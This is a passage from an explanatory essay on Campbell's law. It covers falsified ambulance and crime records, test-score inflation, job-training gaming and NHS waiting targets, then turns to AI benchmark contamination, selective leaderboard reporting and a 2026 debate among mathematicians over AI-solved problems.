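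Wiltshire's ambulance service kept altering its records after the inspectors had named it as one of the worst offenders. Between April 2005 and July 2006, its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls. A wider audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 English services had failed to record response times accurately.

### Washington's crime figures since 2025

Washington's police are again accused of making crimes look less serious than they were. President Donald Trump took control of the city's police force for a month in August 2025, saying that violent crime was getting worse. Local officials replied that it was already falling. Hot Air's *Investigation Finds DC Police Officials Manipulated Crime Stats* (2026) quotes the police union's chairman, Gregg Pemberton, alleging that senior officers went to the scenes of shootings, stabbings and carjackings and told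 officers to report a lesser offence.

Several inquiries followed. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee's *MPD Interim Report* (2025) accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of putting pressure on her commanders that led to inaccurate figures. It drew on interviews in which commanders described classifying offences to keep them out of the daily public report. Smith has denied manipulating the figures, and the committee's Democrats issued a rebuttal, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks*. The office of the city's US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, also found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports in ways that made crime look lower. Neither her office nor the committee found grounds for criminal charges.

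The department's own investigation, which The Washington Times (2026) describes, provides the most specific evidence. Investigators said one captain had downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", an offence that the public daily report leaves out. The captain admitted labelling crimes as less severe than they were and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff". A second official said he had changed classifications to make them more accurate. By May 2026 the department had placed 13 officers on leave.

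The city's inspector general reached a more cautious conclusion in July 2026. The inspection, described in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (Fields, 2026), covered 2015 to 2025. It found that the department's checks on its crime data had broken down, but it did not indicate fraud or intent. It traced some of the trouble to 2013, when the department dissolved an independent unit that reviewed crime reports, ten years before Smith became chief. The interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, accepted all the findings.

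This does not clear the officers, because the inspector general was not mainly looking for culprits. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *MPD Crime Data Reporting Process* (2026), the letter that opened the inspection, gives the objective as assessing the system for collecting, classifying and reporting crime data. A department can have both weak checks and managers who exploit them. The captain's admission is good evidence that pressure produced false records in his case, but it does not establish how much of the city's recorded fall in crime was false.

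Homicide figures suggest that at least some of the fall was real. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* notes that killings, which are among the hardest crimes to hide, have fallen every year since 2023. But these figures are weak evidence about theft, where the captain's 360 changes were.

### A dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Campbell thought the cost-of-living index relatively immune to distortion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles that index, also publishes employment figures, and its report of 1 August 2025 was weak. The bureau estimated that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He alleged that the figures were rigged to make him look bad, but gave no evidence. His economic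 adviser Kevin Hassett defended the dismissal by citing the size of the revisions and arguing that the public needed more reliable figures.

The bureau routinely revises its estimates. It surveys a large sample of employers each month, publishes a first estimate before all of them have answered, and corrects it twice as more replies arrive. A large correction can mean that late replies differed from early ones. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, said that a commissioner could not rig the report because the staff finish the figures before the commissioner sees them. The bureau also checks its monthly estimates once a year against employers' unemployment insurance records, which would tend to expose a lasting distortion.

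The dismissal fits Campbell's first law even if every figure was honest. McEntarfer's successors now know that a president may dismiss them over an unwelcome number. That gives them a motive to shade the figures, although the safeguards Beach described would still hinder them. No one in this case has made an admission comparable to the Washington captain's.

### How false records escape notice

All these methods compare the reported value with something that the person who altered it did not control. In Chicago, this was a second test. For crime, it can be a log of emergency calls, an insurance claim, or a victim survey, in which researchers ask a sample of households about crimes they have experienced. These surveys normally find more crime than the police record, because many victims never report it. A gap is more suspicious if it widens soon after police chiefs come under pressure than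 if it has always been there.

English hospitals had a similar gap. Officially, 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Bevan and Hood do not claim that this discrepancy proves cheating. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, and the National Audit Office had found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time.

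Auditors can sometimes separate mistakes from manipulation. When the Audit Commission spot-checked waiting lists at 41 English health trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Treating every error as deliberate would have exaggerated the problem about sixfold.

Proven cases are still a minimum, because the methods miss so much cheating. Jacob and Levitt measured this by altering real answer sheets in their data and running their own test on them. When they changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the test caught it only 4 per cent of the time. When they changed six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases. When they instead simulated a good teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class, the test wrongly flagged the class only 2 per cent of the time. The estimate of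 4 to 5 per cent also leaves out milder cheating, such as giving pupils extra time, and teachers apparently filling in blank answers at random, which seemed to be quite common.

The other tests can miss false records too. Seidman and Couzens could detect a change in police habits, but a department that had undervalued stolen goods by the same amount for ten years would have looked normal. An ambulance controller who changed late response times to various values between six and eight minutes would leave a much smaller spike than one who typed 7:59 every time.

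Some false records go undetected because nobody wants to check them. Bevan and Hood point out that England had no systematic audit of the hospital and ambulance figures, even though the organisations being rated supplied much of the data. Ministers wanted to announce improvements as much as managers wanted to report them. Of nine cases in which health trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, five were discovered only after outsiders applied pressure.

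### Decisions based on wrong figures

Correcting pupils' answer sheets does harm later, when someone relies on the scores, though it makes that day's lessons no worse. Chicago used the test to decide which children were ready for the next grade, so a teacher who raised a struggling pupil's marks could send him on to harder work and hide that he needed help. The school might also escape probation, and the city would then have less reason to find out why the school's pupils could not read.

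False ambulance times also cause harm after a delay. In Scottish data that Bevan and Hamblin cite, 6 per cent of people reached within 14 minutes of a cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that 8 per cent would have survived if help had come within eight minutes, and 10 per cent if it had come within five. When an ambulance takes nine minutes and the control room records less than eight, the false entry doesn't change that patient's chances. But a manager who believes the target has been met may decide not to pay for another crew, and the next patient then waits nine minutes too.

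Some false records also do direct harm. If an officer never files a burglary report, no detective will look for the stolen goods.

False figures also make it hard to evaluate policies. Seidman and Couzens saw some merit in President Nixon's plan to use Washington as a laboratory for fighting crime, but the altered theft records made it impossible to tell how well the plan had worked. They also distrusted the figures from Baltimore, which was then chosen for a federal programme to cut robbery and burglary by 20 per cent, and they expected the statistics to show that the programme had succeeded.

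## True scores that stop meaning what they meant

A school's average can also mislead the district when nobody has altered an answer sheet. A test of 40 questions covers only a small part of a year's mathematics, and the district uses the results to judge how much pupils know of the rest, much as a pollster uses a thousand voters to judge an electorate. This works as long as pupils know the tested part about as well as the rest. If teachers know what the test will cover and concentrate on it, that may no longer be true, even though the pupils' answers are all their own.

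The testing expert E. F. Lindquist warned of this in 1951, long before Campbell's paper. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes his prediction that continued use of a test would "tend to reduce the correlation" between its scores and the achievement they stood for. Lindquist's reason was that the tested behaviour would become the real objective of teaching, which can happen without anyone cheating.

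### A test of 20 topics out of 100

Suppose a mathematics course has 100 equally important topics, and a teacher spends one hour on each. After an hour on a topic, pupils can answer half of all possible questions about it, and this share is proportional to the time spent. The test covers the same 20 topics every year. If the teacher ignores this, pupils get 50 per cent on the test and would get the same on a test of the whole course.

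Now suppose the teacher notices which topics keep coming up and gives each of them 1.6 hours. That takes 32 hours and leaves 68 for the other 80 topics, or 0.85 hours each. Pupils can now answer 80 per cent of questions on the tested topics (*T*) and 42.5 per cent on the untested ones (*U*). Their knowledge of the whole course is

*K* = 0.2*T* + 0.8*U* = 16 + 34 = 50 per cent.

The test score *S* is simply *T*, so it has risen from 50 to 80 while the pupils know exactly as much mathematics as before. The score overstates their knowledge by

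*S* − *K* = 0.8(*T* − *U*),

which is 30 points here and would be zero if pupils knew the tested and untested topics equally well. Researchers call this *score inflation*.

Pupils can learn more even when their scores are inflated. If the teacher finds 12 extra hours and still gives each untested topic its full hour, *U* stays at 50 and *K* rises to 56, but the 30-point rise in the score makes the gain look five times as large as it is.

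This can happen only because real tests are predictable. If the test drew 20 new topics at random each year, the teacher would not know which topics to give more time. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz examined state mathematics tests from 2006 to 2008 and found that New York's eighth-grade test had covered only 58 per cent of the state's standards in three years, compared with 90 per cent in Massachusetts. Koretz adds that one New York algebra standard, on the angles formed by parallel lines, came up six times in four years, while another, on representing numerical information in different ways, never came up.

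The questions can be as predictable as the topics. New York expected seventh-graders to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10⁴. The test had five questions on this in four years, and four of them listed four such numbers and asked for the largest. A teacher could tell pupils to pick the number with the biggest raised digit and, in a tie, the one with the biggest number in front. They would get the mark without knowing what an exponent is. In the example of the 100 topics, pupils at least knew the 20 topics on the test, but with a trick like this, the score exaggerates their knowledge even of the topic it tests.

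### Seven ways to raise scores

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, distinguished seven ways teachers prepare pupils for a test and classified them by their likely effect on what a gain in scores means. Each is shown here as it might look in a mathematics class.

| Response | What the teacher or school does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
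| Teaching more | Adds lessons | Real achievement, at least up to a point |
| Working harder | Covers more in each lesson | Real achievement, at least up to a point |
| Teaching more effectively | Finds a better way to explain fractions | Real achievement |
| Reallocation | Moves time from some topics to others | Either |
| Alignment | Matches the course to the official standards | Either |
| Coaching | Drills question formats, scoring rules and tricks | Usually inflation, occasionally a fairer score |
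| Cheating | Gives out or corrects answers | Inflation only |

Reallocation is good if the teacher drops something trivial to make room for something important, but it inflates scores if the neglected material still matters for the conclusions people draw from those scores. Coaching can make a score fairer when a question's format is so strange that pupils who know the subject would otherwise get it wrong.

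Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that scores can be inflated even with alignment, which looks like the safest of the doubtful responses because the state has chosen the standards and schools are supposed to teach them. "Score inflation does not require that the test include poorly aligned content", he wrote, because teachers may still neglect other material that matters. He pointed out that some of the most serious known inflation occurred in Kentucky, whose testing programme was built on standards.

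You can't tell from the score alone which of the seven produced it. In surveys, teachers admit to dropping untested material and copying the test's formats in their lessons, but their answers don't show how far scores have drifted from students' knowledge. To measure that, researchers need a second test that teachers haven't prepared students for.

### A familiar test and an unfamiliar one

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, made the first such comparison in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 randomly chosen schools. The table shows the median school's score as a *grade equivalent*. A score of 3.7 is the national average for a child in the seventh month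 of third grade, when the district held its tests.

| Test and year | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 1986, given by the district | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987, given by the district | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990, given by the district | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test, 1990, given by the researchers | 3.8 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived and had recovered by 1990. The published figures suggested that the schools were back where they had been, but the 1990 pupils did about four months worse on the old test than the 1986 pupils had. When the researchers rescored the old test, by then unfamiliar to pupils, against more recent national norms, the median school came out at 3.7, which was exactly average. The district's own test had put it six months above average.

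In 1990, the median pupil scored at the 67th percentile nationally in mathematics on the familiar test and at the 51st on the unfamiliar one. About 750 pupils took both tests, so differences between groups of children cannot explain the gap. The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as the district's but used different kinds of questions, including open-ended ones. They tried it in two other districts to adjust for its greater difficulty. Even after that adjustment, the district's pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on it in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading.

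To test the objection that children don't try as hard on a test that doesn't count, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a *parallel form* of the district's current test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. The parallel form didn't count either, but its results were within one month or two percentile points of the official scores.

The check should also have exposed any large-scale correcting of answer sheets by teachers, because pupils would then have done noticeably worse on the researchers' copy. The sample was small, and practice on the first test may have hidden a small difference, but the district's scores were probably close to what pupils had earned on the test, even though they overstated how much mathematics the children knew.

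The reading results were less clear. The median pupil did about as well on the old test as on the new one, perhaps because reading scores on the new test had hardly risen since 1987, so there was little gain that could be false. The fall in mathematics scores on the old test since 1986 also doesn't prove that children were learning less mathematics. Teachers had been preparing pupils for the old test in 1986, so the 1986 score was probably inflated too.

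The district had no formal rewards or penalties for scores, though teachers felt strong pressure to raise them. Later programmes had higher stakes. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, conclude from Koretz's work that validity evidence gathered when a test has low stakes cannot justify using that test to hold schools accountable.

### State tests and the national assessment

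Researchers often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the second test for whole states. The federal government gives it to samples of pupils, and schools gain or lose little by the results. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test with rewards and sanctions for schools, and the legislature required it to follow NAEP's frameworks. Koretz reports that within two years fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but had not risen at all on NAEP. The gain on the state test was enough to move an average pupil to roughly the 77th percentile of the original distribution. After three years, gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

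Kentucky's test relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, so these results are also evidence that multiple-choice tests are not the only ones that invite coaching. Koretz lists several studies that found similar disparities, including one of Texas by Klein and colleagues (2000). Comparisons across many states have found that such disparities are common but not universal.

Defenders of high-stakes tests reply that the two tests measure different things. If a state teaches more statistics and less geometry, and its own test reflects that change, its pupils should improve more on the state test than on a national test with more geometry. Koretz accepts that this can happen. Tests with similar purposes sometimes gave different results even when little depended on them. In the 1970s, Iowa eighth-graders' scores fell nearly twice as fast on one test as the same groups' scores did on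 another test a year later.

A gap between two tests is therefore an uncertain measure of inflation, since it may reflect a difference in what the tests cover. That explanation is weaker than usual in Kentucky, because the state had designed its test to match the national one, and the difference in coverage would have to be very large to produce a big gain on one test and none on the other. The explanation is stronger when the gap is small or when nobody tried to match the tests.

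In the reply, Koretz also asks what the scores are for. He imagines an employer near Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, which each once had their own standards. The employer would expect the same mathematics from all of them. To that employer, a gain confined to the topics on Virginia's test is inflated, though a Virginia official who cares only about the state's standards might call it real. The Texarkana contractors took the official's view to an extreme when they defined the goal as the score itself.

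Whether high stakes cause false gains is also disputed. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that if stakes alone caused them, the gains would be unrelated to lax test security or cheating by educators. This is a fair challenge to comparisons between states, since educators who corrected students' answer sheets would also create a gap between state test and NAEP results. The challenge is weaker for the 1991 study because it used a parallel form.

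Changing the questions more from year to year would make teaching to the test less effective. But adapting old questions is cheaper, and similar questions make it easier to compare years. Koretz also recalls state officials worrying that teachers and parents would protest against an unpredictable test. Similar questions make the estimate more precise, but it may still be badly wrong.

### AI models and leaked questions

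The firms and researchers who build artificial intelligence models face much the same temptation as the teachers. Their scores come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, list praise, citations, downloads and public trust among the rewards for a top score. The process here is the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a model can do mathematics, and hardly at all about its score on a particular set of problems.

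A *large language model* learns to produce text from a vast amount of writing, much of it from the internet. Many benchmarks are also online, so a model may be trained on the questions and memorise the answers. Researchers call this *data contamination*, and it can happen unintentionally. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a check on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model filled in hidden answers from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, in 57 per cent of cases, far more often than expected by chance. This suggests that GPT-4 had seen many of the questions, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score, because the model could have answered some of them anyway.

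Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's without copying any of them. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that some have done this for SWE-Bench, a test of programming. This would be like tutoring the Texarkana children on similar questions from other tests. Some of the improvement might carry over to other work, as it might for the children.

Outsiders can rarely see what a firm trained its model on. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it advertised the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which Epoch AI created, and both organisations had kept the arrangement secret. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Readers of the score had no way to check whether it kept that promise, although these facts don't show that it broke it.

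Researchers can again check with an unfamiliar test, writing new questions or altering old ones so that memorised answers no longer help. They might change the names in an arithmetic problem, since a model that can solve it only with the original names has not mastered the arithmetic. Kearns cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which changes like this, or simple rewording, shifted models' scores drastically.

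But such a result could mean either that the model memorised the original question or that it is sensitive to wording in general. If it is only sensitive to wording, its score should sometimes go up when researchers reword the questions, whereas memorisation should make the original wording consistently easier. The studies concern models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they are evidence of how benchmarks can mislead, not of how well current systems reason. A contaminated score can also rise while the model really improves, just as a coached class can learn some mathematics.

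Wohnig and colleagues propose keeping questions secret until the test, replacing some every round and running all models under supervision. They compare this with university entrance examinations. Secrecy makes leaks less likely, but others have to trust whoever chooses the questions.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A firm can raise its published score without changing any model. Chatbot Arena is a public website that rates models by having people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. According to Kearns, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues (2025), showed that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted the site's comparisons between models.

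Suppose a firm privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, each of which would earn a rating of 1,200 if enough people voted. With a limited number of votes, each measured rating is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten will be about 1,215 on average. If the firm publishes that version and withdraws the others, it will appear to lead a rival that entered a single, equally good model, even though every vote is genuine and the website has counted them correctly. If the ten versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead will be real, and picking that version is ordinary product development.

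Whether the firm has created a false record depends on the rules. The police who left burglaries out of their files created one, because the clearance rate was supposed to include every complaint. If a leaderboard requires firms to publish all their results, hiding nine of them also creates a false record. If it lets firms test privately and publish what they like, 1,215 is a true score, and the mistake is to think it can be fairly compared with the score of a model that had only one try.

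AI developers often have no settled rules to appeal to. Wohnig and colleagues observe that teams may train on test questions or report only their best results, "often within current norms". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been correct for the model tested, but presenting them all as one model's scores would still create a false record by attributing some of them to the wrong model.

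Leaked questions are harder to classify. The agreed procedure assumes that the model has not seen the test, so a contaminated score is not a valid measurement. But if the questions got into the training data by accident, nobody altered, withheld or misclassified a result. A developer who trains on them deliberately is much more like the Texarkana contractors who taught the actual test questions, although the score may look the same.

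The coached class, which fits neither of Campbell's laws neatly, involves no such ambiguity about the rules. An auditor who re-marked every paper would confirm the 80 per cent, and the pupils can answer 80 per cent of questions on those 20 topics. The figure misleads only when the district takes it as a measure of how much mathematics the pupils know.

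## Damage to the work being measured

Coached pupils can score higher while knowing no less mathematics than before. But Campbell's second law predicts that they will tend to know less than they otherwise would.

The score goes up whether or not the process has been distorted, so researchers need a second measure of the process to demonstrate distortion, preferably one that nobody has a reason to push up. They also need an estimate of what that measure would have been without the pressure. Few studies have both. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) explain why in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a book on American job-training programmes. Researchers often find people acting to raise an indicator, but they rarely know what those people would have done otherwise or how well it would have worked. Many have therefore studied the manipulation of dates and reports, where the motive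 is unmistakable. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues add that such manipulation probably does less direct harm than other responses, so the best-documented cases may be among the least serious.

### Effort moves to the measured task

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard argument in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a teacher can spend an hour on arithmetic, which a test measures well, or on getting children to ask good questions, which nobody knows how to measure. A teacher who likes the job and earns a fixed salary will do some of each. If the school then pays a bonus for arithmetic scores, every hour spent on the children's questions means a smaller bonus. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a school that values both may do better to pay no bonus, even if the test measures arithmetic perfectly.

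Neither a better arithmetic test nor a stricter auditor would solve this problem, because the harm occurs in lessons that neither examines. But the argument depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If children who ask good questions also do better at arithmetic, the bonus gives the teacher a reason to encourage questions. The teacher might also respond to the bonus by working longer, without taking time from other lessons.

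A 2005 study by Brian Jacob, cited by Heckman and colleagues, provides some evidence that teachers do redirect effort toward what is measured. It examined the penalties for low test scores that Chicago introduced in 1996. Achievement in mathematics and reading rose sharply, but teachers also shifted away from science and social studies, where little depended on the results. They placed more children in special education and held some back a year pre-emptively. Whether the children were worse educated as a result depends on how much science is worth giving up for better reading, and on how much of the gain in reading was real.

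A British trial found a milder effect. Jobcentre Plus, the public employment agency, gave teams bonuses for meeting five targets, some of which it could measure more precisely than others. According to Heckman and colleagues, the bonuses affected the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on the less precise measures of quality. Staff apparently put their extra effort into the work that was measured more precisely, as Holmström and Milgrom would expect, but without a noticeable fall in quality.

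### Choosing people who will do well anyway

Blau had seen employment officers concentrate on the clients who were easiest to place. Later researchers tried to measure the damage this does, and much of their evidence comes from the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). Under this law, the US federal government paid local agencies to train people who were poor or had trouble finding work. Agencies received extra money if they met certain standards, such as having a given share of trainees in work at the end. An agency could therefore earn more by enrolling people who would have found jobs without its help.

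Enrolling the applicants most likely to find work can be wasteful, but it isn't always. Suppose training would raise one applicant's chance of a job from 70 to 75 per cent and another's from 20 to 40 per cent. An agency with one place looks better if it enrols the first applicant, although the second would gain four times as much. But if training would raise the first applicant's chance from 60 to 80 per cent and the second's from 20 to 25, enrolling the first puts more people in work. The enrolment records look much the same in both situations. To tell them apart, researchers have to estimate how the trainees would have fared without training. They can do this by offering places to some eligible applicants at random and comparing them with the rest.

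JTPA went through an experiment of this kind. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, an article with the same title as the book, found that the short-term results used to judge agencies were only weakly related to the long-term effects of training, and sometimes negatively. Yet they estimated that the gains or losses in efficiency from choosing easy cases were small. These findings are compatible because, if an applicant's job prospects are a poor guide to how much training will help, an agency that selects people by their prospects will enroll some who benefit a lot and some who hardly benefit.

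Koning and Heinrich (2013) found something similar in the Netherlands, where contracts with job-placement firms gradually moved from partial to full payment by results. Firms selected easier clients, but this had little effect on the programmes' outcomes. Full payment by results seemed to increase the number of jobs found for the more employable clients, but not how long they kept them.

The evidence on hospitals is less reassuring. Heckman and colleagues describe a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues of public "report cards" on hospitals' performance. After the report cards appeared, hospitals took less severely ill patients, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the overall effect was harmful. The results may differ from those for job training because a very sick patient whom a surgeon avoids can lose far more than a job seeker who misses a training course of doubtful value.

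### Attention gathers around a pass mark

A school judged by the percentage of pupils above a pass mark gets no credit for improving a child who will still fail, or one who was certain to pass. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested whether teachers respond to this incentive. They compared Chicago pupils with similar scores in an earlier grade, some of whom took the state test just after the federal No Child Left Behind Act attached consequences to it and some the year before. If the new rules had made teachers work harder for everyone, pupils of all abilities should have gained.

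Pupils in the middle of the range improved in reading and mathematics, while the weakest generally did not. Neal and Schanzenbach found the same pattern after Chicago's own reforms of 1996. The pass marks were harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and which pupils improved varied accordingly. This makes it more likely that teachers were concentrating on pupils near the mark.

This is better evidence of redirected attention than of a worse education. The weakest pupils mostly did not share in the improvement, which is different from learning less than before. The middle group's gains were also on the test used to judge schools, so some of them may be score inflation. A separate test for pupils at every level could have shown how much the middle group had learned and whether the weakest had lost ground in anything the state test left out.

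English hospitals have a similar cutoff, as they are supposed to start most planned treatment within 18 weeks of a referral. Medical Xpress' *Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target* (2023) describes a study that found the target had altered the pattern of waits at that point. A hospital could produce this effect harmlessly by speeding up treatment for patients who would otherwise have waited 19 weeks, but it could also do so by postponing sicker patients who have waited only ten. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how ill the patients were as well as how long they waited.

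### Waiting for a better day to report

In the programme's first decade, JTPA agencies could also choose when to report whether a trainee had a job, up to 90 days after training ended. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied how agencies used this choice. The best strategy was to report trainees with jobs immediately and delay reporting the others until they found work or the 90 days ran out. This raised the measured employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent. The reported jobs were real and the rules allowed the delay, so nobody had falsified a record, but the extra 11.3 percentage points did not come from better training.

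Agencies could also choose which year an unemployed trainee would count in. Suppose an agency needs 60 per cent of its trainees in work to win an award. On the last day of the year it has reported 100 people, 63 of them employed, and it has ten more who have finished training but have no job. If it reports all ten, its rate falls to 63 out of 110, or 57 per cent, and it loses the award. If it reports five, the rate is exactly 60 per cent, and it can report the other five next year. An agency with 70 employed trainees could report all ten and still win. An agency with only 55 could also report all ten, because it has already missed the award and reporting them now keeps them out of next year's rate.

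Courty and Marschke found that agencies behaved much like this. They kept unemployed trainees longer than employed ones, but let the unemployed ones go sooner near the end of the year, especially if the agency was doing very well or very badly against its standard.

Courty and Marschke checked whether the agencies had only moved dates around or had also affected the training itself. They measured how much training raised people's earnings, which did not earn agencies any awards. The increase was smaller in agencies that moved dates more. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people trained in June gained less. Courty and Marschke concluded that staff were taking time away from training to manage their figures.

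This is some of the most direct evidence for Campbell's second law, because the damage appears in the result the programme existed to produce. It isn't conclusive, because agencies chose whether to manipulate their dates, and a badly run agency might both train people poorly and rely more on timing. Bad management doesn't explain the June results as easily, although people who train in June may differ from those who train in other months.

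In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke proposed a broader way to look for such behaviour. They compared the correlation between a performance measure and an organisation's true goal before and after the measure began to count, and treated a fall in the correlation as a sign of gaming. The test still requires a separate measure of the goal. It also detects only a loss of validity, which can happen without any harm to the process, as with the coached pupils.

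### Hospital targets that seem to have worked

English hospitals provide some of the best evidence that measurement doesn't always damage the work being measured. In 2000, patients could wait up to 18 months for planned hospital treatment. The government lowered the limit to 12 months in 2003, six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. It published each hospital's waiting times and threatened managers who did badly. According to OHE, a health economics research organisation, this policy became known as "targets and terror".

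Scotland had a similar health service but did not copy England's regime of public ratings and sanctions. Carol Propper and colleagues compared the two countries in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) and found that long waits became rarer in England relative to Scotland. This makes it unlikely that waits were simply falling everywhere, though England was changing other health policies in the same years. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), they also looked for hidden harm and found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

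In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for harm from the four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments. A hospital might neglect work outside the target, or make its waits look shorter than they were. Using data from all 155 English hospital trusts, they found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of any of the harms critics had predicted. Their result doesn't explain why patients surveyed in 2004–05 reported longer waits than the official figures showed, and it can't rule out harm in aspects of care that the hospitals' data did not cover. It is still a serious result because they included every trust and looked for specific kinds of damage.

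Later research did find that the target had changed medical decisions, though apparently to patients' benefit. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, summarises the results. The researchers compared actual waits, which bunched up just before four hours, with the smoother pattern they would have expected without a target. They estimated that the target had shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment in the emergency department and admitted more patients to hospital wards, which raised costs, but mortality fell by 14 per cent.

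The fall in deaths suggests that the target was not distorting care, although the admissions data alone might have suggested that it was, since doctors were sending people to expensive beds to meet a time limit. VoxEU, an economics website, explains why the researchers credit the shorter waits and not the extra admissions. Mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, but it did not fall more where admissions had risen more. When the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but shortened waits just as much. The researchers do not call this proof, because the groups may have differed in other ways.

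Campbell described only a tendency, so a few successful targets don't refute him. But they are evidence against assuming that the second law holds wherever the stakes are high, as they were for English hospital managers. The target for emergency waits may have succeeded partly because a long wait is itself bad for a patient, so most honest ways of shortening it do some good, even if the hospital acts only to meet the target. The second law is probably a better guide to indicators such as test scores, which people can raise without doing anyone any good.

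### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

People may also come to treat an indicator as the aim itself and pursue it without needing a reward. This is hard to demonstrate because someone who values the indicator for its own sake behaves much like someone who is rewarded for improving it. Researchers would have to remove the reward and see whether the behaviour continued. In September 2026, mathematicians began arguing publicly about whether something like this was happening in their field.

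On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Tao had long been optimistic about AI, and Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

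The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they complain that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the work until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies now rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, picked out the new methods or given credit for earlier work. The medallists also worry about students, whose supervisors often give them problems mainly to develop their skills. They think even a good idea from an AI would be of little use to the field unless people were willing to take it up and pass it on.

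Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics is in a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him understand later lessons. He still refused to sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that some mathematicians mainly want to understand things and solve problems to get there, while others mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding as a means. For the second group, a solved problem is the goal rather than a proxy for understanding, and he didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong.

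Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) adds two objections. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race, argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Verified machine proofs would simply give mathematicians more to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than output, but he blames mathematicians too. Universities have judged them for decades by counting papers and citations, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at what those institutions reward. If he is right, mathematics had adopted a doubtful indicator well before AI companies took an interest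 in the field.

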